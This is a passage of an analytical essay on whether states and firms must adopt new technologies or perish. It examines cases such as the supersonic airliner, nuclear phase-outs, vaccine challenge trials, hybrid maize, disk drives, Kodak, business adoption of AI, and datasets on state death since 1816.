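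Scientists largely avoided publishing on the use of reflective particles in the atmosphere to cool the Earth until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Researchers then planned two outdoor experiments with such particles, but neither took place. Governments will not use the method without evidence that it is safe, and opponents have prevented the experiments that might provide that evidence. Heninger considers the method's risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but this is hard to know without the same experiments.

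Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes how a city council shut down a test of a related method, spraying sea salt to brighten the air. But this restraint may not last. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) finds that people increasingly present these methods as an emergency remedy, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

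The companion study on nuclear power, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates what Americans would save if reactors were as cheap to build as in South Korea, where they cost about a quarter as much. Construction accounts for $120 of the $150 that a megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity now costs, so the total would fall to $60. Heninger assumes that nuclear power would then be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the country would save $16 billion a year. The change would also save lives, mostly those of people who now die from air pollution.

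Coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so this calculation assumes all of it is replaced. Natural gas had taken much of coal's share, and Heninger finds almost no direct saving from replacing gas. The lost value was therefore probably larger in earlier decades.

The German figures are better because they come from a study of plants that actually closed. Italy has had no working nuclear plants since 1990. An Italian government put the total cost of abandoning nuclear power at more than €50 billion, but it was trying to reverse the policy and so had reason to choose a high figure. Neither country has been ruined. Both can import electricity from France, which gets about 70% of its power from reactors, and Germany still has a larger economy than France. Both could also return to nuclear power, as Belgium decided to do in 2025 when it repealed its phase-out law.

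The estimate for vaccines is the weakest of the three. A challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them, takes about two months. The ordinary final trials of the first Covid vaccines began in July 2020 and took four months. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) therefore assumes that challenge trials could have ended the pandemic two months sooner. It spreads the total American cost of $10–22 trillion evenly over 25 months and estimates that the United States alone would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares monthly deaths before and after the vaccines, gives only 20,000 lives saved.

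But according to the same study, preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months. Preparation that began in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, would have finished in September at the earliest, and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when the ordinary trials did. The saving therefore depends on either preparing the trial faster than the study's eight-month minimum or infecting volunteers directly from sick patients, which Heninger calls speculative. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate of one to eight months saved. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, however, quotes experts who thought such trials unnecessary because ordinary ones could recruit 30,000 to 40,000 people while infection was widespread.

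Heninger's account of the ethics boards is more convincing than his total. People blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but rarely thank it for a vaccine that arrives early, so boards have strong reason to be slow.

His colleague Rick Korzekwa raises the main doubt about all three cases in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). He writes that it is unclear who could have captured the value, so the real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Society can forgo a trillion dollars even if no single actor turned down more than a small part of it.

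### Three reasons for not building

People may decline a technology because it is worth less than its supporters claim, because opponents block it, or because they fear the harm it would do. They have resisted an incentive to develop it only if opposition or fear of harm stopped something valuable. The airliner failed mostly because it was not valuable enough, since nobody would finance it privately after 1971. But Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* credits campaigners against sonic booms with defeating it, and they could well have made the difference, because the margin in the House was 11 votes. The campaigners also reduced the aircraft's value, because an airliner that cannot fly supersonically over land has fewer routes. Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST* blames politics and business interests rather than economics.

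The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more cases. Unbuilt technologies are as easy to overlook as the surviving abstainers in section 1, and Maas adds in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that when people notice one, they tend to assume it would never have worked. In some of his examples, people seem to have held back despite an incentive to go ahead. Treaties ended the weather control that the United States had attempted during the Vietnam War, and a Soviet committee stopped an early computer network called OGAS. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

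Other entries on Maas's list are doubtful. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone decided against it. Maas also includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, but most historians of Japan reject the claim that there was one. He acknowledges that it is often hard to tell why a project ended, so his list shows that restraint happens but not how often. Heninger's cases can't show this either, because AI Impacts chose them by looking for examples of restraint.

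### Rivals without armies

These cases don't show that a state can safely give up a technology its survival depends on, because nobody can conquer a country with an airliner or a power station. A government that gives up reactors risks higher electricity bills, and if the decision is a mistake, it can still reverse it decades later.

The cases do test claims about displacement, however, and Halaby's warning was one. Concorde's makers got the technology, no agreement restrained them, and they used it to compete for Boeing's customers. The warning still proved wrong, because the supersonic airliner gave them no advantage and the 747 was a better substitute. Nuclear power did offer an advantage, but it was modest, and imports partly replaced it. In the vaccine case, ethics rules worked much like an enforced agreement, because they bound all the companies that wanted to sell in the same markets.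 Russia approved its own vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial, and this did no visible harm to Pfizer or Moderna.

The objection also helps explain why opponents of civil technologies win so often. Horwitch says national defence had shielded projects such as the atomic bomb from criticism at home, and thinks the airliner was perhaps the first large government project that foreign rivalry could not save. Even military projects sometimes lost this protection. The United States built only two prototypes of the B-70 supersonic bomber and abandoned its nuclear-powered aircraft, but by then it had missiles that could do much the same job.

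## Farms and firms that adopt new technology or close

Pan American dropped its plan to buy Concordes and was not harmed, because no rival could use them to carry passengers more cheaply. Firms have less choice about adopting a technology that lowers costs. Farming is the standard example, because thousands of farms sell the same grain and none can set its price.

### Cochrane's treadmill

In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane compared farmers to people on a treadmill. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Determinants of Farm Size and Survival* summarises his model. A new method lowers costs, and the first farmers to use it profit. As others adopt it, the total harvest grows and prices fall, which forces out less efficient producers.

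Suppose a sack of grain sells for 10 and costs 9 to grow, and a new method cuts the cost to 7.

| Stage | Price | Profit with the old method | Profit with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few farmers have adopted | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Most farmers have adopted | 7.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The price falls so far because people don't eat much more when food is cheap. If a 1% price cut leads them to buy only 0.2% more, a 5% larger harvest lowers the price by about 25%.

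The adopters end up with a profit of 0.5 a sack, half of what everyone earned before, much like the players in section 1 when both adopt. A farmer who used to live on the profit from 1,000 sacks now has to sell 2,000. That takes more land, and neighbours who are losing money may have some to sell. Cochrane also thought that many new techniques were profitable only on farms above a certain size.

A farmer who keeps the old method may still stay in business for a long time. If 2 of the 9 is the value he puts on his own work, his other costs are only 7, and he has 0.5 a sack left after covering them. He is badly paid, but if he owns his land, nobody can make him leave.

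### Hybrid maize and the fall in the number of farms

The switch to hybrid maize was one of the fastest changes in American farming. Breeders cross inbred lines to make seed that yields more than the older, wind-pollinated varieties. Sutch (2008) reports in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that farmers planted hybrids on about 0.1% of the country's maize land in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960.

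Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of hybrid seed in each state and district:

*P* = *K* / (1 + exp(−*a* − *bt*))

Here *P* is the share in year *t*, *K* is its ceiling, *b* is the speed of growth and *a* sets the starting date. The share climbs from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years when *b* is 1, and in eight years when *b* is 0.5.

Griliches (1960) argued in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that profit explained most of the differences between places in the adoption of hybrid corn. Hybrids reached a 10% share in parts of Iowa in 1936 but in parts of Alabama only after 1948, largely because seed producers bred varieties for the biggest markets first. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, but a 15% gain is 9 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 60 and only 3 on land that yields 20. In the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas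 and South Dakota, the share levelled off at 30 to 60% because the seed was not profitable on the poorer land, and farmers there could decline it indefinitely.

Sutch doubts that hybrids were clearly worth buying even in Iowa in 1936. They yielded at least 1% more in 164 of 166 comparisons from field trials, but he argues that a higher yield does not guarantee a higher profit. He credits the early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. One hybrid variety then withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936 well. On this account, many farmers adopted the seed before anyone could show that they needed it. Going back was hard once they had bought tractors and fertiliser tanks and stopped saving their own seed.

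Hybrid maize seed spread mainly because existing farmers switched to it. Its share of Iowa's maize land rose from 0.7% in 1933 to 99.5% in 1943. The number of American farms fell only from 6.8 million in 1935 to 5.9 million in 1945, so unless Iowa was very unusual, most of that land stayed with the same farmers.

The great fall in farm numbers came later. USDA Economic Research Service figures show 2.9 million farms in 1970, half as many as in 1945, and its *Farming and Farm Income* lists 1.88 million in 2024. The treadmill could have caused this fall with a delay, since tractors, fertiliser and better seed kept arriving. But in 1982 the economists Yoav Kislev and Willis Peterson argued instead that wages outside farming had risen faster than the price of machinery, so people left for better jobs and the farmers who stayed used machines to work more land. According to Country Guide, they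 found that replacing labour with capital in this way accounts for most of the growth in farm size between 1930 and 1970.

A farmer who sells up to take a factory job at twice the income has not been ruined, but the census shows one fewer farm either way. Both explanations can be true, because farmers may leave in response to both falling grain prices and rising wages elsewhere. The wage explanation makes the fall in farm numbers much weaker evidence for the develop-or-die claim than it looks.

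Many small farms also survived because the households running them had other income. In 2024, about 86% of American farms were family farms with less than $350,000 in gross income, and most of these households earned the larger part of their living elsewhere. Cochrane's model leaves out this alternative form of protection. The official count is broad, though, since a place that sells $1,000 of produce a year qualifies as a farm. Large family farms, about 5% of the total, produced half of the output by value.

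Quotas on peanuts and tobacco worked like an enforced agreement among growers to limit production. They supported prices and prevented better methods from leading to a glut. Congress ended both quota systems in the early 2000s.

### Disk drives and the 77 cases

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, warned that good management can ruin a firm. His main example in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) was the computer disk drive. In the late 1970s the established makers sold 14-inch drives for mainframe computers, and their customers wanted more storage. New firms began selling 8-inch drives, which held far less but fit into smaller computers. The established makers' customers had no use for the smaller drives, so the makers held off making them. The 8-inch drives then improved enough to take over the mainframe market too. By Christensen's count, two-thirds of the 14-inch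 makers never introduced an 8-inch model.

All of the makers of 14-inch disk drives eventually left the industry, including the one-third that adopted the smaller 8-inch drive, usually about two years late. A late adopter could survive, though. Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, shelved its 3.5-inch prototypes in the mid-1980s and lost the market for drives in portable computers to a new firm, Conner Peripherals. Seagate brought out a 3.5-inch drive in 1988, bought Conner in 1996 and is still one of the largest makers of disk drives.

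Christensen said his theory should be tested by comparing it with many historical cases. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did this by asking roughly 80 experts about the 77 examples in his first two books. They looked for four elements: established firms were steadily improving their products, the improvements went beyond what customers needed, the firms were able to respond to the newcomer but failed to, and they lost a substantial share of the market as a result.

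Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) reports that 53 of the 77 cases had the first element and 17 had the second. King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) reports that in almost 40% of cases the established firms could not have responded, and in almost 40% no newcomer displaced them. Only seven cases had all four elements.

Finding all four elements in only seven of 77 cases is weaker evidence against Christensen's theory than it sounds. If the elements were unrelated, only four or five cases would have all of them, and any theory with four requirements would score poorly on such a test. On the other hand, when experts disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer in Christensen's favour. Two contributors to MIT Sloan Management Review (2016) rejected their conclusions.

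The develop-or-die claim requires that firms could have responded and that those firms suffered. It doesn't require that products exceed customers' needs, which is the part of Christensen's theory that held up worst. Postal services, for example, don't meet the first condition, because they had no good answer to email. Even though Christensen chose these examples to show established firms in trouble, many of the firms kept their markets.

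King gives more ordinary explanations for the seven matching cases, such as the pension and other commitments that burdened old steel companies. For online retailing, he points to probability. If 100 start-ups each have a 2% chance of overtaking the leading shop, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, however well the shop is run.

### Kodak and Fujifilm

Kodak pursued digital photography, although business writers often present it as having ignored the technology. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, and the company later consulted Christensen on how to respond to digital imaging. For a time Kodak was the largest seller of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

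Kodak had made its money on film, which customers had to keep buying. Digital cameras need no film, so the new business was much smaller, even for a market leader. Willy Shih, a former Kodak executive, argues that the company had huge advantages in making film but none in electronics, and that its existing obligations were too large for a small digital company to meet. The digital camera business then collapsed too, as people began taking pictures with their phones. Shipments fell from about 120 million cameras in 2010 to about 8 million in 2021.

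Fujifilm, Kodak's Japanese rival, made digital cameras too, but it put more effort into finding other uses for what it knew about thin chemical films, such as coatings for flat screens. By 2017 it was a $21 billion business, and cameras brought in about 5% of that. Its chief executive said Kodak had aimed to be a digital company, which was "a small business and not enough to support a big company."

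Kodak developed the technology, adopted it and went bankrupt, while Fujifilm survived by depending on it less. The comparison is a little unfair to Kodak, because Fujifilm already had a large copier business with Xerox, while Kodak had spun off its chemicals division in 1994, before it knew how badly it would need one. Kodak also survived its bankruptcy, emerging in 2013 as a much smaller company.

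### Why competition does not always speed innovation

If competition forces firms to innovate, more competition should produce more innovation. Kenneth Arrow made part of the case for this in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) by showing that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a monopolist's product earns 60 and a better one would earn 100. The monopolist would gain 40 by switching, and a newcomer would gain 100. If development costs 70, only the newcomer will pay for it.

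That changes if the monopolist expects the newcomer to succeed and leave it with a profit of 10. Its choice is now between 100 and 10, so the new product is worth 90 to it, more than the 70 it would spend. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in reply to Arrow in 1982. The product is no better than before, and the monopolist develops it only because a rival will get it otherwise, which is one of the five conditions.

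Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that beyond a certain point, more competition discourages innovation. The figures below are invented to show why.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of a firm level with its rival | 20 | 5 |
| Profit of a firm that leads | 50 | 50 |
| Profit of a firm that is behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from moving ahead of a level rival | 30 | 45 |
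| Gain from catching up with a leader | 20 | 5 |

Fierce competition gives firms with similar technology more reason to innovate, because they can escape it by pulling ahead. It gives a firm that is behind less reason, because catching up only brings it into a price war. As competition increases, one of the similar firms takes the lead sooner, so more industries consist of a leader and a follower with little reason to innovate. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an inverted U. Aghion and his colleagues found this shape in the patents of British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013 and found a mildly negative relation instead, so the shape may depend on the country or on how far apart its firms are in technology.

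Firms under pressure can also try to block a new technique by non-market means. Economists usually assume that a technique will spread if it makes a better or cheaper product. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, calls this a Darwinian model and points out that those who stand to lose have good reason to reject the market outcome. They can turn to a parliament, a court, a licensing agency or a mob, so a technique that would have succeeded in the market may never reach it.

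### How slowly markets remove weak firms

Selection is slow enough to leave large differences in efficiency between firms in the same industry. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. The gap that ruins Cochrane's farmers is much smaller, at 1.29 to one (a cost of 9 against 7).

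Some of the productivity gap between plants comes from measurement. Economists often have to infer output from sales, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. But in the studies Syverson cites, 60 to 80% of a plant's advantage or disadvantage remains a year later. If 80% remains each year, about a third is left after five years. If 60% remains, less than a tenth is left. Less productive plants are also more likely to close, but other unproductive plants take their place.

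Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete shows that distance can protect inefficient firms. Concrete hardens within hours, so a plant competes only with its neighbours. Syverson found fewer very inefficient plants where construction is dense and customers have several plants to choose from. A firm far behind the best in its industry can survive if the best is 200 miles away. This supports Winter's point in section 1 about weak competition.

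### Ordinary firms and artificial intelligence

Consultants and software companies now tell firms of every kind to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) or fail. Estimates of how many have adopted it depend on how surveys word the question. In mid-2025 the US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. Late that year the bureau asked instead about AI use in any business function, and the figure was about 18%. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, reported 20% for 2025 among firms with at least ten employees, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones.

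*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, gives a much higher figure. In their survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, around 70% of firms were using AI, but more than 80% of firms reported that it had made no difference to their productivity or employment over the past three years. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but only 39% reported any effect on its operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it had little reason to understate the benefits.

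None of these surveys shows whether firms without AI are more likely to close. Even if such firms did close more often, it would be hard to tell whether the lack of AI was the cause. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger and more productive firms use AI more, and productive firms would tend to last longer even if AI had no effect.

The closest evidence on survival is about an older generation of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, uses Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 to study American manufacturers. Adopting AI lowered productivity and profits in the short run, especially at older businesses. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster. This comparison excludes early adopters that closed, so it doesn't show whether adopting early was safer.

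AI can also destroy a firm's market, as digital cameras destroyed Kodak's, and adopting AI may not help the firm. Chegg, an American company, sold students subscriptions to homework answers. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Chegg announced an assistant built on the same model. Its shares lost almost half their value in one day that May, when it said it was losing new customers to ChatGPT. In October 2025 it cut 45% of its staff.

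Most firms are less exposed than the companies competing to build AI, because they buy it and can usually buy the same tools later. But if they wait, rivals may cut prices in the meantime, as on Cochrane's treadmill. The executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If rivals' costs fell by the same percentage and they passed all the savings on to customers, the profit of a firm with sales of 100 and costs of 95 would fall from 5 to about 3.7, and a firm with the same sales and a profit of 1 would start to lose money.

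## Two centuries of data on technology and the survival of states

Records on states go back much further than surveys of firms that use AI. Researchers have used the state records to measure how quickly countries adopted new machines and how many countries disappeared. These counts also include the uneventful cases that, as section 1 explained, are easy to overlook.

Each of the main datasets covers only part of the develop-or-die claim. Some record the adoption of technology and others the survival of states, but none tracks what happened to states that refused a technology.

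### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

Milner and Solstad studied the adoption of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They had more than 90,000 observations, each of which is one year's percentage change in the amount of a technology per person in one country. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so a country that sends fewer telegrams because it has telephones does not appear technologically backward.

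They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Their answer is that adoption speeds up when states share power more evenly. They measure a state's power by its average share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. If *s* is each state's share and *n* is the number of states, the concentration of power in a given year is

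*C* = √[(sum of all *s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The table gives the result for some imaginary worlds of five states.

| Shares of power | Concentration |
|---|---|
| 20% each | 0 |
| One state with 40%, four with 15% | 0.25 |
| One state with 60%, four with 10% | 0.5 |
| One state with everything | 1 |

The real figure has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

In the model, a government decides how far to support a new technology that established firms oppose and consumers want. Later it may get into a dispute with another state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker one backs down, but if they are roughly equal, both stand firm and a conflict follows. Suppose both stand firm only when their strengths differ by less than 1 point. If possible opponents range evenly from 10 points weaker than the government to 10 points stronger, one dispute in ten becomes a conflict. If they range evenly from 2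 points weaker to 2 points stronger, half of disputes do. In the second case, a little extra strength is much more likely to change the outcome, which makes the technology more valuable to the government. The firms that oppose the technology would also suffer from a defeat, so they lobby less hard against it.

Milner and Solstad add a supply-side reason. When a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep a technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.

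The estimated effect is large. When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, adoption speeds up from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. After ten years at the faster rate, a country would have 72% more of a typical technology per person, compared with 52% more at the slower rate. As Milner and Solstad's theory implies, the effect grows by about 20% when they leave out televisions and cash machines, which are little help in a dispute with a foreign power.

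Particular rivals seem to matter less than the global distribution of power. Milner and Solstad also measured changes in military spending by each country's neighbours and by the great powers, giving more weight to those nearby. A rise of one standard deviation in this spending goes with at most a few tenths of a percentage point of extra adoption a year. This slightly weakens the develop-or-die claim, which is about a rival who might attack. But military spending is a crude measure of threat, since a neighbour that spends more may be an ally.

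The study used a Granger test to find out which change came first. The test checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Past concentration improved forecasts of adoption, but past adoption did not improve forecasts of concentration. This makes it less likely that new technology caused the shifts in power, at least over a few years. The result does not prove that the shifts in power caused the adoption, because something else could have changed power first and adoption later.

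The results also call for caution because the 90,000 observations cover only 188 years, and every country has the same concentration figure in a given year. Concentration also changes slowly, so the data include far fewer than 188 independent tests of the theory. In the yearly data, concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Its estimated effect shrinks by more than a third once Milner and Solstad allow for the spread of democracy, but remains substantial. Steel and energy use are partly technologies themselves, but removing them from the measure of power made the effect slightly larger.

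The paper's own example is Sweden's railways. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century, and private attempts had failed. One objection was that trains might spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out between Russia and an alliance that included Britain and France, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

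People had known for years that railways could move troops, so fear probably did change the decision. It is less clear that the concentration of power did, because it had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which on the main estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A nearby war between great powers seems a simpler explanation for such an abrupt change. Sweden was also adopting railways in anticipation, as its leaders were not initially worried about a direct attack. The episode does not show what would have happened if they had kept refusing.

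The study as a whole likewise measures adoption, not survival. Milner and Solstad say they are not trying to explain why some countries adopt faster than others, and they do not track how the slow adopters fared. Their evidence therefore supports only the weak form of the claim. It also comes mostly from civil technologies, and they acknowledge that their theory may fit sensitive military technologies, such as missile guidance, less well.

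### How states end

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to her book *State Death*. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) reports that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in all. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

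The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now. The average state therefore had about a 0.5% chance of disappearing each year, or 5% over a decade and almost 50% over the whole period, so a nineteenth-century ruler had good reason to fear that his state would be eliminated.

However, technological weakness may not have been the main reason states died. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) tested several explanations and found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer state, and neither can trust the other's promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between them in the late eighteenth century, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Fazal calls the relationship between a state's power and its survival "tenuous".

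That is the most direct statistical evidence against the strong form of the claim. If rivals regularly destroyed states that fell behind, weak states should have died much more often than strong ones. But a large country can be powerful but technologically backward, as China was. Some weak states may also have survived because they were remote, so their survival is weak evidence that a state between two rivals could safely refuse modern weapons.

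Diplomatic recognition also seems to have helped states survive. African and Asian countries that had only trade agreements with the colonial powers were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, where those powers had embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with the Indian states of Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later took over all three. The lack of missions may have reflected Britain's plans more than it caused the takeovers, since Britain had little reason to send diplomats to a state it hoped to absorb.

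Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although neither changed any borders. She attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and later enforced. Nuclear weapons made great powers more wary of war, and trade let countries obtain foreign resources without seizing land.

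As a result, states could be weak and still survive. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. Dozens of poor countries with few modern weapons have kept their independence since 1945. But Fazal notes that fixed borders also helped create failed states and very long civil wars, so the people of these countries were not necessarily safe.

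State death is also not always permanent. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, as Poland did, and nationalist resistance made this more likely. Bankrupt firms usually have no such way back, though a state's population may suffer terribly before the state returns.

The decline looks smaller if we count attempts to seize part of a country. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that such attempts remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised, unlike attempts to conquer whole states. The political scientist Dan Altman has counted 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. So the risk of displacement has fallen much less than the risk of elimination.

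Any list of recognised states also leaves out groups like the Māori tribes and the Moriori. Lemke's *How States Die* includes such groups by defining a state as any state-like body that controls a populated territory, whether or not others recognise it. According to a review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, defeat in war also raises the risk of death for these unrecognised groups. Their death rates appear to have fallen even more after 1945 than those of recognised states.

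Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt to take a whole recognised country. Fazal had suggested in an interview after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 (E-International Relations, *Interview*) that Ukraine could be seen as a buffer state between NATO and Russia. The invasion therefore fits her explanation of which states are in danger, but it challenges the norm that was supposed to protect them. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal, 2025) describes that norm as crumbling. The extract in RealClearWorld, *Conquest Is Back* (2025), calls the invasion an outlier because of its scale and warns that other countries may be tempted to try conquest if Russia keeps some of the land.

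The finding that states now rarely die by force still holds after the invasion of Ukraine, which has lost territory but survived as a state. But the invasion makes that finding a less reliable guide to the future. The norm against conquest is a form of substitute protection that works only while strong countries are willing to enforce it. President Trump's talk in 2025 of annexing Canada and Greenland casts doubt on whether the United States, the norm's main sponsor, is still committed to it. If enforcement ends, the rate of state death before 1945 may become the better guide, and Fazal expects countries that border great powers to be in the most danger.

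### Weapons from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution

Two centuries is a short period for testing the long-run version of the claim that Dafoe defended. In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues looked at almost 10,000 years. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and recorded which societies controlled them at the turn of each century. For each of these 373 societies, they noted which of 46 military technologies it used, from metals and armour to horses and fortifications. They then tested which conditions predicted the level of military technology a century later.

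One theory they tested says that a larger world population contains more potential inventors, and that inventors can do more when they have more existing technology to build on. If *T* is the level of technology, *N* is world population and *k* is a constant, then

*dT/dt* = *kNT*

so doubling both population and technology makes technology grow four times as fast. Rivalry has no place in this equation. Another theory gives it a large one. Nomads on the Eurasian steppe learned to fight on horseback with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows, and the farming societies within their reach had to respond with armour, crossbows, better walls and cavalry of their own.

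The data supported both theories. The table shows the change in military technology, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor a century earlier.

| Factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Related language to well-armed societies | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm productivity | 0.020 |
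| Size of the society | No clear effect |
| Sophistication of government, money and writing | No clear effect |

These effects are small over a single century, but they accumulate because a society's existing technology is by far the best predictor of its later technology. The result for farm productivity did not hold in every check.

The effect of iron and cavalry fits the develop-or-die claim, since these technologies made a society's neighbours more dangerous. But iron was also useful for making things other than weapons, and the Silk Routes carried ideas as well as armies. Turchin and colleagues found no clear effect from the level of weaponry in nearby areas once they allowed for the other factors, which is surprising if fear of neighbours drove adoption. Their time steps may explain this, because a frightened society could copy its neighbour's weapons within a few decades, too quickly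 for the delay to show in the data.

The study also can't separate selection from anticipation. When a region acquired a leading society's weapons, that society may have conquered the region and brought them, or the region's people may have copied them. Turchin and colleagues leave that question, the most important one for the strong form of the claim, to later work.

Some regions joined the network of shared military technologies thousands of years after others. Most were far from Central Asia, and many of their people had presumably never seen the weapons they lacked, so these regions are examples of isolation more than of refusal to adopt new weapons. Turchin and colleagues also caution that their method cannot prove causes, since a factor they did not measure could explain the pattern.

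### Who gains from a new technology

Even when a technology spreads, states do not benefit from it equally. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers one explanation in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. As Milner and Solstad summarise it, he argues that how a military innovation spreads and then changes the balance of power depends on how much money and organisational change it requires.

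The cases in earlier sections show why both demands matter. Dreadnoughts were extremely expensive, but a navy that already ran battleships knew roughly how to use them, so Germany could join the race almost at once. China could buy modern warships before 1894 but did not build the central funding and command that would have made them effective. A state can therefore adopt the equipment and still fall behind, and another may go without it because it cannot pay rather than by choice.

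Horowitz's two demands also complicate the five conditions. Many rivals will get an innovation that is cheap and easy to use, but a state that declined it can catch up quickly, as the Waikato tribes did with muskets in a few years. If an innovation takes decades of reorganisation, fewer rivals will master it, but a state that starts late may not have enough time. Declining is most dangerous when a hostile rival has already mastered an innovation that others will be slow to learn.

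Jeffrey Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that a country's economic rise depends more on how widely it uses general-purpose technologies, the kind that can improve almost every industry, than on dominating invention in a few new industries. The usual theory holds that such dominance lets a country rise by collecting monopoly profits while it leads. General-purpose technologies take a long time to spread, and they spread faster where many ordinary engineers and mechanics know how to use them.

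He compares the two theories in three periods.

| Period | Usual emphasis | Ding's emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution | Profits from cotton textiles | Wide use of iron, and many skilled mechanics |
| The United States and Germany overtake Britain | New industries such as chemicals | Manufacturing with interchangeable parts, and many mechanical engineers |
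| Japan challenges the United States in information technology | Japan's strength in making key electronics | Wider use of computers in the United States, and more computer scientists |

Japan is the most useful case because the theories predict different results. From 1960 to 1990 its leading industries grew faster than America's, so the usual theory predicts that it would have kept catching up. Instead, its progress towards American income and productivity levels stalled in the 1990s, while the gap in computer use widened. But Japan's property and stock markets had also crashed around 1990, so slow computerisation was probably not the only cause.

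Three periods are too few to establish a general law, and Ding is explaining economic rank, not survival. Britain lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany, but neither conquered it. Still, if Ding is right, a country can let others invent a general-purpose technology and lose little, provided it trains enough people to use it. Refusing to use the technology at all would do much more harm, but the harm would build up over decades, giving the country time to reconsider.

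## Models and an experiment on races towards a dangerous technology

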